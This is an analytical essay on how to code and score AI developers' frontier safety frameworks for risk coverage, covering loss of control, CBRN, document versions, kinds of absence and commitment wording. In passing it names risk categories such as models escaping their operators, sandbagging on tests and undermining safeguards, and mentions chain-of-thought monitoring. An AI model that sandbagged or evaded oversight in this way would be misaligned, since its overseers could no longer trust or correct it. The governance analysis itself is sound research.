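The Code provides the best argument for a match. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one way this could happen. Google's safety report on a recent model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also treats the subjects together, assessing ML R&D risks under the heading "Loss of Control".

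However, that chapter has a separate assessment of loss-of-control risks, which suggests that assessing ML R&D capabilities doesn't fully cover them. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still be able to switch the system off, and a model could escape its operators without being good at research. In its framework, Google describes ML R&D capabilities as a risk factor for several kinds of harm, including misuse. One of Google's reasons for protecting a model with these capabilities is that a thief could use it to build more powerful ones, in which case a human would still be in control.

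The evidence favours "related" as the default. A coder should give partial credit only if the framework connects automated research to people losing control of a model. Even Google's two ML R&D thresholds differ here. The automation threshold describes a model that replaces whole research teams, which is close to the Code's wording. The acceleration threshold requires only that a model has substantially sped up AI progress, which could happen with people directing every step.

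Whether automated research counts as loss of control doesn't affect Google DeepMind's coverage figure, because its stealth threshold already fills the loss-of-control cell. It does matter for a framework like version 2.2 of Anthropic's, where automated research was the only candidate for that cell. In METR's list of 12 frameworks, the decision moved the number that cover autonomy from six to eight. The same shift in the loss-of-control column would raise its coverage from 50% to 67%, and coverage across all four of the Code's risks by about 4 percentage points.

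### Is CBRN covered if only two of its four parts have thresholds?

CBRN combines four hazards that need different materials and skills. A framework with thresholds for only biological and chemical weapons is a partial match. Analysts can give such a framework full credit for covering any of the four hazards, no credit unless it covers all four, or a quarter of a point for each one it covers. In the opening section's grid of four frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind name CBRN as a whole, Meta names two parts and G42 names one. Coverage in the CBRN column is therefore 100% under the first rule, 50% under the second and 69% under the third.

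One argument for the first rule is that a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which no chatbot can supply, so a developer may reasonably worry more about biology and chemistry. This argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which need only a radioactive source and a way to spread it. An analyst who accepts the argument is making a judgement about risk that readers cannot see from the word "covered".

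As a side effect, the second and third rules reward vague wording. Google has one critical threshold for all of CBRN, which refers to "reference scenarios" that the framework does not list. Google gets full credit under any of the rules, while Meta loses points for being specific about what it covers. A developer that uses the umbrella term also may not test all four hazards equally. In Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, one test of safeguards has the heading "CBRN" and another has "Chemical & Biological Harm".

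Recording chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately would be fairer, with a distinct code for frameworks that use only the umbrella term. The analyst can still publish a single CBRN column, with the rule for combining the four parts next to it. Readers could then see that some frameworks receive full marks only for using the term "CBRN".

### May one passage fill two cells?

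A threshold for cyberattacks fits two of the Repository's subdomains: weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities. The first covers what people do with a model and the second covers what the model can do, but developers usually address both in the same paragraph.

If each passage may fill only one cell, the result depends on what counts as a passage. The coding above counted each threshold as a passage and found 4 covered subdomains. If the coder counts each of Google's four domains as a passage, CBRN and cyber share a cell, and the merged domain for ML R&D and misalignment fills one cell instead of two, so coverage falls to 3 of 24 subdomains, or 13%. If passages may fill any number of cells, a coder could add targeted manipulation and AI security vulnerabilities, the latter because the framework addresses the theft of model weights. Coverage would then be 6 of 24, or 25%.

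The counting rule affects Meta's framework more, relative to its size. The framework names chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, which all belong to one subdomain. Its coverage is 4% under the one-cell rule and 8% if the same passages also count towards dangerous capabilities.

Slattery and colleagues reasonably put each risk in a single subdomain so that it could be found in one place in their database. An analyst measuring coverage needs to know whether a framework addresses each risk at all, and one safeguard can reduce several risks. A passage should therefore be allowed to receive two codes, provided that it would qualify for each on its own and the coder notes which words justify each one. The theft of model weights, for example, should not be coded as covered if the only relevant text describes a security measure that protects against another listed risk.

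### How finely to divide

Coarse categories hide omissions. In the study of 200 large companies by Saeri and colleagues, "weapons & cyberattacks" was one of the five risks that made up over half of all acknowledgements. Some of those companies may have had biological weapons in mind, but a bank that mentions AI-assisted hacking gets the same code, so the total doesn't show which concern is more common. The problem is worse at the level of the seven domains, where Google DeepMind gets credit for malicious use as a whole even though its framework has no threshold for fraud.

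Fine categories produce many cells, most of them empty. For 12 frameworks, the Code's four risks make 48 cells and the Repository's subdomains make 288. If every framework covered as many subdomains as Google DeepMind's does here, 240 of the 288 would be empty. The 1,725 individual risks in the Repository's database would make 20,700 cells, and coders would have to separate hazards that no framework distinguishes. Documentation also takes more work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) published a score, quotations and reasoning for each of 780 pairs of developer and criterion (12 developers and 65 criteria). Rare categories also make it harder to measure whether coders agree.

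It is usually better to code on the finer list and report on the coarser one, because an analyst can merge cells afterwards but can't split them without rereading the frameworks. The finer list should include only distinctions that developers would act on. The distinction between weapons and cyberattacks clearly qualifies. Google recommends the same level of security for both but gives different reasons: defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, while automated cyber-defence could offset some of the damage from a stolen model. Dividing CBRN into four is harder to justify for Google's framework alone, since the same threshold would fill all four cells, but it is worthwhile if the grid also includes frameworks like Meta's and G42's that name only some of the four.

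## Which text is coded and what an absence means

Besides their frameworks, developers publish system cards (reports on a new model's abilities and test results), usage policies for customers, research papers and, more recently, explanations of how they comply with particular laws. Any of these may address a risk that the framework leaves out. The analyst must therefore decide which documents to read, which version of each, and what to record when they don't mention a risk.

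### Frameworks alone, or everything public

SaferAI has tried both. For its first ratings, in 2024, it read everything that developers had made public, including system cards and research. For the later study, Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and they give three reasons:

- A framework is a formal commitment to keep managing a risk, while a system card or paper may only record what a developer did on one occasion.
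- Some developers publish far more than others, so reading everything could favour the larger companies.
- System cards vary in depth, even between two models from the same developer.

Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (unscripted attempts to make a model misbehave) in 2022. If its framework doesn't mention the practice, a coder can't tell whether Anthropic still does it or dropped it after one experiment. Sometimes coders have no system card to read. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

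The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes the wider approach. Its evidence includes system cards, papers, news reports and a 35-question survey, which only five of the nine companies answered. The Institute admits that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

Analysts who read only frameworks count a risk as missing if it is treated in another document. Stelling and colleagues accept this because they chose criteria that they think developers ought to document publicly. But the choice of documents can reverse a ranking. They put Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

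Their defence is stronger for depth than for breadth. Analysts can reasonably expect a developer's framework to state its thresholds and who may override them. It is less obvious that the framework should cover every risk, so an analyst who counts risks has more reason to check other documents.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists long-range autonomy only as a subject for further research. But OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several safeguards that bear on autonomy, including training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools. An analyst who codes only the framework would miss these safeguards, but one who also codes the post would credit OpenAI for practices it could change without revising the framework.

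### Compliance documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, while version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was still in force. Stelling and colleagues could have treated either document as Anthropic's framework, and they chose the policy because they considered it more comprehensive. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin considers the compliance framework weaker and objects that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, choosing the compliance framework could have lowered Anthropic's score.

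OpenAI also has two documents now. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Code. The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Since the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, a coder who finds no manipulation threshold in the Preparedness Framework should check the newer document before reporting a gap.

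Which document to code depends on the question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, states in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that Anthropic addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. An analyst should code the policy to find out what Anthropic has volunteered to do, and the compliance document to check coverage of the risks named in California's law.

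A sensible compromise is to code the framework together with any public document it requires the developer to produce. For Anthropic, this would add the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for safety work, and the Risk Reports, which assess the company's models. Version 3 introduced both. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long chapter on misalignment, with a threat model and an overall risk assessment. This rule excludes unrelated papers, but not everything in the included documents is a commitment. Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as public goals, not "hard commitments", so the codes should show which document each passage came from.

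### Which version

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls "a comprehensive rewrite", replaced it on 24 February 2026, and four more versions had followed by July. Stelling and colleagues closed their assessment before the rewrite, so their Anthropic scores apply to a policy that is no longer in force.

The table below lists the framework versions for five of the developers that analysts assess most often. The middle column shows the versions the Future of Life Institute used when it compared frameworks with the European Code.

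| Developer | Version assessed in 2025 | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 (14 May 2025) | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2 (15 April 2025) | 2, with a rewrite under way |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Meta | 1.1 (14 July 2025) | Probably a later one |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | Probably a later one |

OpenAI's entry needs some care because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI announced on 1 September that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, still linked to the April 2025 update.

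The evidence that Meta and xAI have replaced their 2025 texts is indirect. The Institute's 2026 index reports that all five companies "published and updated" frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In OpenAI's case, that phrase could refer only to the new compliance document, so it doesn't prove that Meta or xAI replaced its text. However, the index also credits Meta with "loss-of-control provisions", so Meta's empty loss-of-control cell in the opening section's grid is probably out of date.

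METR's December list, the Institute's comparison with the Code, and the study by Stelling and colleagues all use versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks that have since been replaced. Their OpenAI entries probably still hold. According to the Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so it matters which edition a quoted SaferAI score comes from.

Archives can lag too. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* dates the policy to 15 October 2024, which is the date of version 2.0, seven versions before 3.4. An older copy of METR's index lists NVIDIA as not yet having published a framework and links to a draft of xAI's. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from the draft before publishing the final version, so the draft is a poor substitute for it.

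An analyst can't tell from the version number alone how much to recode. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy differed from 2.1 only in a footnote, which excluded more kinds of insider from the scope of a security standard. But in version 3.3, also numbered as a minor update, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Changes in two cells can also cancel out in the total. In the opening grid, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a full entry for CBRN and a partial one for loss of control. In version 3.4, the weapons thresholds at the start of the policy's table name only chemical and biological weapons, while another threshold concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A strict coder could change CBRN from 1 to 0 and loss of control from 0 to 1. The two cells would still add up to 1, even though Anthropic had rewritten the policy behind both.

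Companion documents need dates as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October 2026 the company removed a goal on red-teaming its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic removed the goal because the company had met it, but a coder who compared the Roadmap before and after that date might conclude that Anthropic had abandoned the work. Analysts therefore have good reason to save a copy of every document on the day they code it, along with its version number and effective date.

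### Document, section, passage or span

The unit of coding is the piece of text that receives a code. It can be a whole document, a section, a passage of a few sentences on one point, or a text span (the exact words that justify the code).

Coding whole documents is quick and suits an archive like AGORA, where people mainly want to find relevant texts. But it doesn't record where or how extensively a document covers a risk. A framework that mentions persuasion once, only to exclude it, could get the same tag as one that sets a threshold for it.

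Coding by section keeps the developer's structure, but it can miss risks that the developer discusses under another heading. Sections are also hard to compare between companies, since one developer may give a risk its own chapter while another lists three risks in a table.

Coding a passage on its own usually keeps a claim together with its reasons, but mainly loses context from elsewhere in the document, such as a definition or an exception in a footnote. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, one column of the table lists the company's own plans and another lists its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. A coder who sees a passage from the second column without its heading could easily mistake it for a promise.

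Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, show how to code text spans. To find out which AI risks and policies the two countries already saw in similar ways, they read 44 government and company documents line by line in the original languages. They adapted AGORA's taxonomy, which was designed for whole documents, to individual spans by adding categories and refining the definitions. A span could have several tags, so if a sentence named a risk and proposed a new institution to deal with it, the coders made an entry for each.

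They then compared the entries from the two countries and rated the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap in every major risk category except privacy. The quotations helped with terms such as transparency, which both countries use in largely the same sense, although older Chinese rules apply it to recommendation algorithms. Document-level tags would have shown the agreement but not the difference in context.

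The study also shows why analysts shouldn't treat the number of spans as a measure of concern. It included about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, yet the number of quotations from each country was fairly balanced. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute much of the difference in quotations per document to length and relevance, with long Chinese company white papers yielding especially many. Allowing several entries per span raises the count further. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions AI research, weapons development and the global balance of power, so one sentence could produce three entries, as many as if a developer had spread the same content over three sentences.

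Spans have another limitation that matters more for risk coverage, which is that a coder can't highlight something the developer didn't write. The coder can identify an empty cell only after reading the whole document and collecting the spans for each risk. A coverage study probably works best when coders read by passage, save the exact span as evidence, and assign the final code to the cell. They can then compare passages that support different codes, such as a promise and its exception.

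### Four kinds of absence

A cell can be empty for four different reasons:

- **Silence:** the developer doesn't mention the risk.
- **Reasoned exclusion:** the developer mentions the risk, declines to include it and explains why.
- **Deferral:** the developer doesn't include the risk yet but commits to studying it.
- **Treatment in another document:** the developer says where else it deals with the risk.

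Silence, meaning an unexplained omission, seems to be the most common kind of absence. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers don't say why they leave out risks such as harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Meta come closer because they give general criteria for including a risk, but neither says which criterion the excluded risks fail. A coder should still record silence in such a case, because the developer hasn't applied its criteria to the risk in a way that readers can examine.

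Cohere gives a reason for excluding radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication. Stelling and colleagues quote its argument that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear theoretical account of the threat. A critic could answer this by pointing to better studies. Still, Cohere scored no more than 10% on SaferAI's criterion for justifying exclusions, so assessors don't necessarily find a stated reason adequate.

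That explanation accounts for only two of the four parts of CBRN. METR's list has no entry for Cohere on the other two, chemical and biological weapons, but a list of covered risks can't show whether the company gave a reason for leaving them out.

OpenAI responded differently to a similar lack of evidence. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduces "Research Categories" for risks that could be severe but don't yet meet its criteria. These include nuclear and radiological risks and autonomous replication, much the same risks that Cohere rejects. OpenAI says it is working on threat models and evaluations for them, so it has deferred these risks rather than rejecting them. A deferral can become outdated, though. OpenAI linked to this update in September 2026, more than 16 months after introducing the categories.

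Anthropic's remark on persuasion falls somewhere between an exclusion and further study. In version 2.2, the company recognised that highly persuasive models might be a risk, but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Like Cohere, it gives immature knowledge as its reason. The word "yet" suggests a deferral, but not a plan to improve that understanding. The Future of Life Institute's summary also mentions consultation with experts. If that consultation was continuing, it would count as further study. If it had ended with the decision to leave persuasion out, the remark would be closer to an exclusion.

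A codebook could settle this by counting a statement as a deferral only if it names continuing or future work on the risk. Under that rule, OpenAI's Research Categories qualify and Cohere's statement, at least as quoted, does not. Anthropic's remark qualifies only if the consultation was still going on, so the coder should check the original wording, not a summary. That code would apply only to version 2.2, because Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

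OpenAI's decision on persuasion is the clearest case of a company addressing a risk outside its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the decision in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline saying that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The two descriptions are compatible, because OpenAI kept some measures against persuasion but removed the risk from the document that could require it to hold back a model.

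A reference to another document should count as coverage of a risk only if it names the risk. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic says that its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address concerns other than catastrophic risks. A coder can use this to decide where to look for risks such as discrimination or fraud, but it doesn't establish that the policy or the research covers them. If coders gave credit for every risk that isn't catastrophic, one general sentence would count as coverage of more than half the risks in a list like the Repository's.

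### Should all four count as zero?

The simplest argument for scoring all these absences as zero is that none of them gives the framework a threshold or a safeguard for the risk. A developer's explanation for not testing for a danger doesn't make a dangerous model safer. If the score is meant to measure what frameworks commit developers to do, the reason for an omission doesn't matter.

Partial credit would also be easy to exploit. A framework that covers 4 of the Repository's 24 subdomains has 17% coverage. If a reasoned exclusion earned half a point, the developer could raise that to 58% (14 out of 24) by adding one page explaining why the other 20 don't belong, without running any new evaluations. An analyst could give credit only for good reasons, but would then be grading arguments instead of measuring coverage.

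On the other hand, a single zero gives developers no credit for candour. Cohere and Anthropic exposed themselves to criticism by giving reasons, yet they get the same code as a company that never mentions the risk. If journalists compare only the totals, developers have little incentive to explain their choices. A single zero also doesn't show which follow-up is needed. That could be questioning the developer about a silence, examining the reasons for an exclusion, checking whether the study promised in a deferral has taken place, or reading another document that the framework refers to.

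How an analyst codes an absence can change the coverage figure. In METR's December 2025 list, 2 of 12 frameworks, or 17%, cover manipulation. Suppose an analyst classes Anthropic's remark as a deferral and OpenAI's persuasion measures as treatment in another document. Giving each half a point raises the figure to 25%. Leaving both cells out of the calculation gives 2 out of 10, or 20%.

A better solution is to keep the zero in the coverage figure and record the kind of absence in a second code. The analyst would report 17% for manipulation and add that, of the ten frameworks that don't cover it, one defers the risk and one refers to measures elsewhere. The analyst would need to check the other eight for stated reasons before calling them silent. Frameworks then get no coverage credit for explaining an omission, but readers can still see which companies gave reasons. The second code takes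 extra work, and coders may disagree about it, especially when deciding between exclusion and deferral. Those disagreements can't change the coverage figure, because both count as zero.

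## Mention, threshold, evaluation and safeguard

An empty cell can stand for four kinds of absence, and a filled cell is at least as ambiguous. If a yes-or-no coder accepts any mention, a developer that names cyberattacks in half a sentence gets the same 1 as a developer that states which capability would worry it, how it tests for that capability and what it will do if the test finds it. This matters because frameworks don't differ much in how many risks they name. Stelling and colleagues found that 9 of their 12 developers monitor between two and four areas of risk. Much of the difference between companies therefore lies in what they say about each risk beyond naming it.

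### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the share of the listed risks that a framework mentions. Depth is how fully it treats the risks it mentions, which analysts can judge by looking for a threshold, an evaluation and a safeguard.

For one framework and a list of *m* risks, let $c_j$ be 1 if the framework mentions risk *j*. Let $t_j$, $e_j$ and $s_j$ be 1 if it has a threshold, an evaluation and a safeguard for that risk, and 0 if it doesn't. Breadth *B* and depth *D* are then

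$$B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j \qquad\qquad D = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m}(t_j + e_j + s_j)}{3\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j}$$

Depth is undefined for a framework that mentions none of the risks. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all possible components that the framework contains.

Suppose one developer names all four of the European Code's specified systemic risks and sets a threshold for each, but describes no evaluations or safeguards. Its breadth is 100%, its depth 33% and the product 33%. Another developer names only two of the risks but has all three components for both, so its breadth is 50%, its depth 100% and the product 50%. The first developer would rank higher if coders counted mentions but lower if they counted components.

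Depth is a poor figure to publish alone, because a developer can lower it by disclosing more. A framework that fully treats three of the four risks and omits the fourth has a depth of 100% and a breadth of 75%. If the developer adds that it has begun to study the fourth risk, depth falls to 75% and breadth rises to 100%, although nothing in the framework has got worse. The product of the two stays at 75%, so readers need both depth and breadth to see what changed.

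### Three ways to code a cell

A yes-or-no code is the quickest to use, but the codebook has to define what counts as a "yes". If a mention is enough, the coverage figure measures only breadth. Requiring a threshold instead excludes every risk that a developer is still studying.

An ordered scale seems like an improvement. A coder could give 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for a threshold, 3 for an evaluation and 4 for a safeguard. This order follows the logic of an if-then commitment.

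Frameworks don't always fill in the steps in that order. If every other component requires a mention, a cell can have nine combinations of components. It can have no mention, or a mention with any of the eight combinations of threshold, evaluation and safeguard. The scale has a place for five of these nine, but not for a cell with a safeguard and no threshold.

Some cells probably have a safeguard but no threshold or evaluation. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere describes no risk thresholds and scores 0% for testing what its models can do. Yet it lists measures such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring outputs, and it runs evaluations to check that its models follow these guardrails. If one of the measures addresses a listed risk, a coder who records the highest step reached gives that risk's cell a 4. A coder who stops at the first missing step gives it a 1. A coder who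 counts the components, including the mention, gives it a 2, the same score as a cell with only a mention and a threshold. That score doesn't distinguish a developer that already has a measure against a risk from one that has only said when the risk would start to worry it.

The order also rests on the doubtful assumption that a safeguard without a threshold is incomplete. This is often true for a capability that no model has yet, because nobody can tell when the developer would strengthen its protection. But for child sexual exploitation, which Cohere's framework covers, a safeguard that always applies is better than one that applies only once a model reaches a threshold.

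A profile records mention, threshold, evaluation and safeguard separately. Analysts can convert profiles into a scale afterwards, but they can't recover a profile from a single score such as 2. Profiles take more work, because coders make up to four decisions per cell instead of one. A grid of 12 frameworks and 24 risks needs as many as 1,152 decisions.

### Profiles of real cells

The codes below rest on passages that Stelling and colleagues quote or describe, and on OpenAI's own account of its categories.

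| Cell | Mention | Threshold | Evaluation | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: CBRN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI (April 2025): biological and chemical | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI (April 2025): nuclear and radiological | yes | no | planned | no |
| Anthropic (version 2.2): cyber operations | yes | no | consultation only | no |

A model reaches Amazon's CBRN threshold if its instruction would enable "a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Amazon's evaluations include uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a task with and without the model. When a model reaches the threshold, Amazon says it will add measures to stop users from drawing out the capability and to protect the model's weights. These measures apply to all of Amazon's thresholds, but they count as CBRN safeguards because reaching the CBRN threshold triggers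 them. Naver, the South Korean internet company, mentions a few safeguards without connecting them to any area of risk, so they fill no cell.

In OpenAI's framework, the commitments for a risk depend on its category. Biological and chemical risk is a "Tracked Category", with thresholds, regular evaluations and safeguards such as monitoring usage and limiting access to vetted users. Nuclear and radiological risk is a "Research Category", for which OpenAI has promised evaluations but set no threshold. A coder who only counts mentions would score both as 1. Even careful readers can confuse the two categories. Stelling and colleagues describe long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as "tracked subcategories" in one passage and as research categories in another. OpenAI's own description supports the latter, so their profile should be a mention with work in progress.

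Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, listed cyber operations among the capabilities that "require significant investigation and may require stronger safeguards than ASL-2 provides". ASL-2 was the level of protection Anthropic already applied to its models. The company planned to consult experts on how far models could help both attackers and defenders, and it acknowledged that the defensive uses might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. Under the codebook, that consultation isn't an evaluation, because the policy set no threshold for a model to reach. A looser codebook could count it, which would raise this cell's depth from 0% to 33%.

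Some frameworks set several thresholds for a single risk but describe safeguards more fully at the lower ones. G42 details its deployment safeguards for the lower three of its four levels, but not for the highest. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning at the lower of two misalignment levels. At the higher level, where such monitoring would no longer work, it offered only continuing research. Under a codebook that accepts a safeguard at any level, both companies get a "yes". Coding the highest threshold separately would be more informative, since the developer expects the greatest danger there.

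### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, grade how well a framework addresses each criterion instead of recording whether a component exists. They adapted their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. For example, a developer should state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. The criteria are divided into four equally weighted groups, and within each group the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

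The scale has seven steps:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The developer does not mention the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement |
| 25% | Partial treatment with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think that distinguishing absence from minimal presence takes more precision than grading the middle. A single sentence can therefore raise a criterion's score from 0% to 10%, while a developer in the middle of the scale has to add much more to gain any points.

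Total scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matches the best-scoring company on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
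| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The totals are low partly because Stelling and colleagues measured companies against an ideal that they don't claim the industry can already reach. On a few criteria, every company scored 0%. None, for instance, promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The best total would be 63% if measured against the peer ceiling instead of the ideal.

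Most of the frameworks lack detail on thresholds and safeguards. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, mostly because they use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

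Stelling and colleagues scored each company by criterion rather than by risk, so their scores can't fill in a grid of risks. For example, Microsoft's 75% for matching the methods of realistic attackers in its tests applies to its whole framework. An analyst who wants to know whether Microsoft tests as carefully for cyberattacks as for biological weapons has to check the quoted passages.

### Four domains and a lower score

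One criterion, on known risks, comes close to a conventional coverage figure. Half of it depends on whether the framework covers the main risks in the literature. Stelling and colleagues suggest four domains: cyber-offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind is the only company that covers all four, but it scores 43%, compared with 63% for OpenAI.

The other half of the criterion asks whether the developer justifies what it leaves out. The two halves have equal weight:

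| Company | Coverage of known risks | Justification of exclusions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 43% |

OpenAI's framework has no category for manipulation, but it matches Google DeepMind's on coverage because it gets credit for splitting loss of control into more parts: long-range autonomy, replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). A simple count of the four domains would give Google DeepMind 100% and OpenAI 75%.

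The gap of 20 percentage points therefore comes entirely from exclusions. Rewarding OpenAI here makes sense because it publishes criteria for including a risk and names the categories it might add. Google DeepMind's 10% is harder to understand. Under the published rules, a framework can satisfy the exclusions criterion either by justifying what it omits or by covering all the suggested domains and dividing loss of control further. Stelling and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with doing both things the second option requires. They may have had a good reason for the low score, such as the company not explaining how it chose its domains, but a higher score seems more consistent with the rule as written.

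This criterion makes up 5% of the total score, so raising Google DeepMind's exclusions score from 10% to 50% would add two points to its total, enough to put it ahead of Meta. More importantly for coverage, the average combines what a framework covers with how well the developer explains what it leaves out. That suits a study of how companies identify risks, but anyone who quotes the 43% and the 63% as coverage figures will conclude that OpenAI covers more of the four domains, when it covers fewer.

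### Presence and quality

Stelling and colleagues warn that their criteria test whether a framework describes the required processes, "not whether those processes are well-designed". A developer can score well for defining a threshold even if it is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. It can also score well for promising an outside audit even if the auditors it then hires lack expertise or independence.

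The upper steps of the scale do reward quality, but it is the quality of the description. To score 75%, a framework must show "expertise and careful consideration". Amazon scored 90% for how precisely it defines its security measures, partly because it gives almost three pages of detail and names particular encryption standards. This detail lets an outsider check more, but it doesn't establish that the measures would stop a determined thief.

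Graded scores can show changes that a profile misses. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the threshold for AI research gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A profile records a threshold in both versions, but SaferAI's scores for thresholds fell. An analyst who uses profiles can keep some of this information by noting whether each threshold includes a number or a named test.

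*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had earlier proposed judging quality directly, when only four companies had published frameworks. The rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more concrete. Graders mark a framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). For credibility, for example, they judge how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. They look for a clear causal path from the framework's rules to lower risk, empirical evidence and agreement among experts. Another criterion, robustness, covers safety margins and what happens if one safeguard fails.

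These questions are closer to what the public wants to know, but they are much harder to answer consistently. Alaga and colleagues say that many of their criteria are difficult to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell the six marks apart and that few people could credibly do the grading. They suggest surveys, Delphi studies or audits with access to confidential information. They did not grade any frameworks. Stelling and colleagues replaced broad qualities such as robustness with specific practices, and they expect a framework that scores well on their criteria to do well on the broader rubric too. That is plausible, but testing it would require grading the same frameworks both ways.

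### Coding "may" and "as appropriate"

Frameworks contain many sentences that sound like commitments but leave the decision to the developer. For example, xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in an emergency. A coder who looks only for a safeguard will count this as one, although the wording doesn't require xAI to shut anything down.

An analyst can test a commitment by asking whether an outsider could describe how the company might break it. Naver, for example, says it will evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, so it would break this commitment if four months passed without an evaluation. A company that says only that it "may" evaluate its models does not break its word if it never does so.

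The word "if" doesn't weaken a commitment by itself, since every threshold is a condition. What matters is who decides whether the condition holds, and how. A codebook could use these rules:

| Wording | Example | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A duty with a trigger that others could check | Naver evaluates every three months | Firm |
| A duty that depends on the company's judgement | G42 seeks outside advice "as deemed appropriate" | Discretionary |
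| A permission | xAI "may" shut down a system | Discretionary |
| A duty with optional contents | OpenAI requires safeguards at its "High" level but lists only "potential safeguards" | Firm for having a safeguard, discretionary for each measure |
| A duty with an exception | Anthropic's version 2.2 allows weaker safeguards if a competitor lacks equivalent ones | Firm, with the exception noted |
| A research aim | Google DeepMind is "actively researching approaches" to advanced misalignment | None, with the deferral noted |

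Searching for keywords is a poor substitute for reading the whole sentence when judging how firm a commitment is. "May" often describes a danger, as in "models may help novices", rather than a company's commitment. "Appropriate" can appear in a fairly firm sentence. Amazon says that if its safeguards prove inadequate, it will not deploy a model until it has added "appropriate additional safeguards". Amazon judges what is appropriate, but it has still ruled out deploying the model as it is. "We will consider pausing" contains the firm word "will", but commits the company only to thinking about a pause.

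Stelling and colleagues score discretionary language lower than firm language, but they combine this with other qualities in one number, so the score may not show why a framework lost marks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and G42 all scored 50% for defining their deployment safeguards, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost marks because of discretion. OpenAI gave details without explicitly committing to the measures, and Google DeepMind listed measures that its response "may include". Anthropic gave details for one level of protection but only broad outcomes for the next, and G42 left out its highest level.

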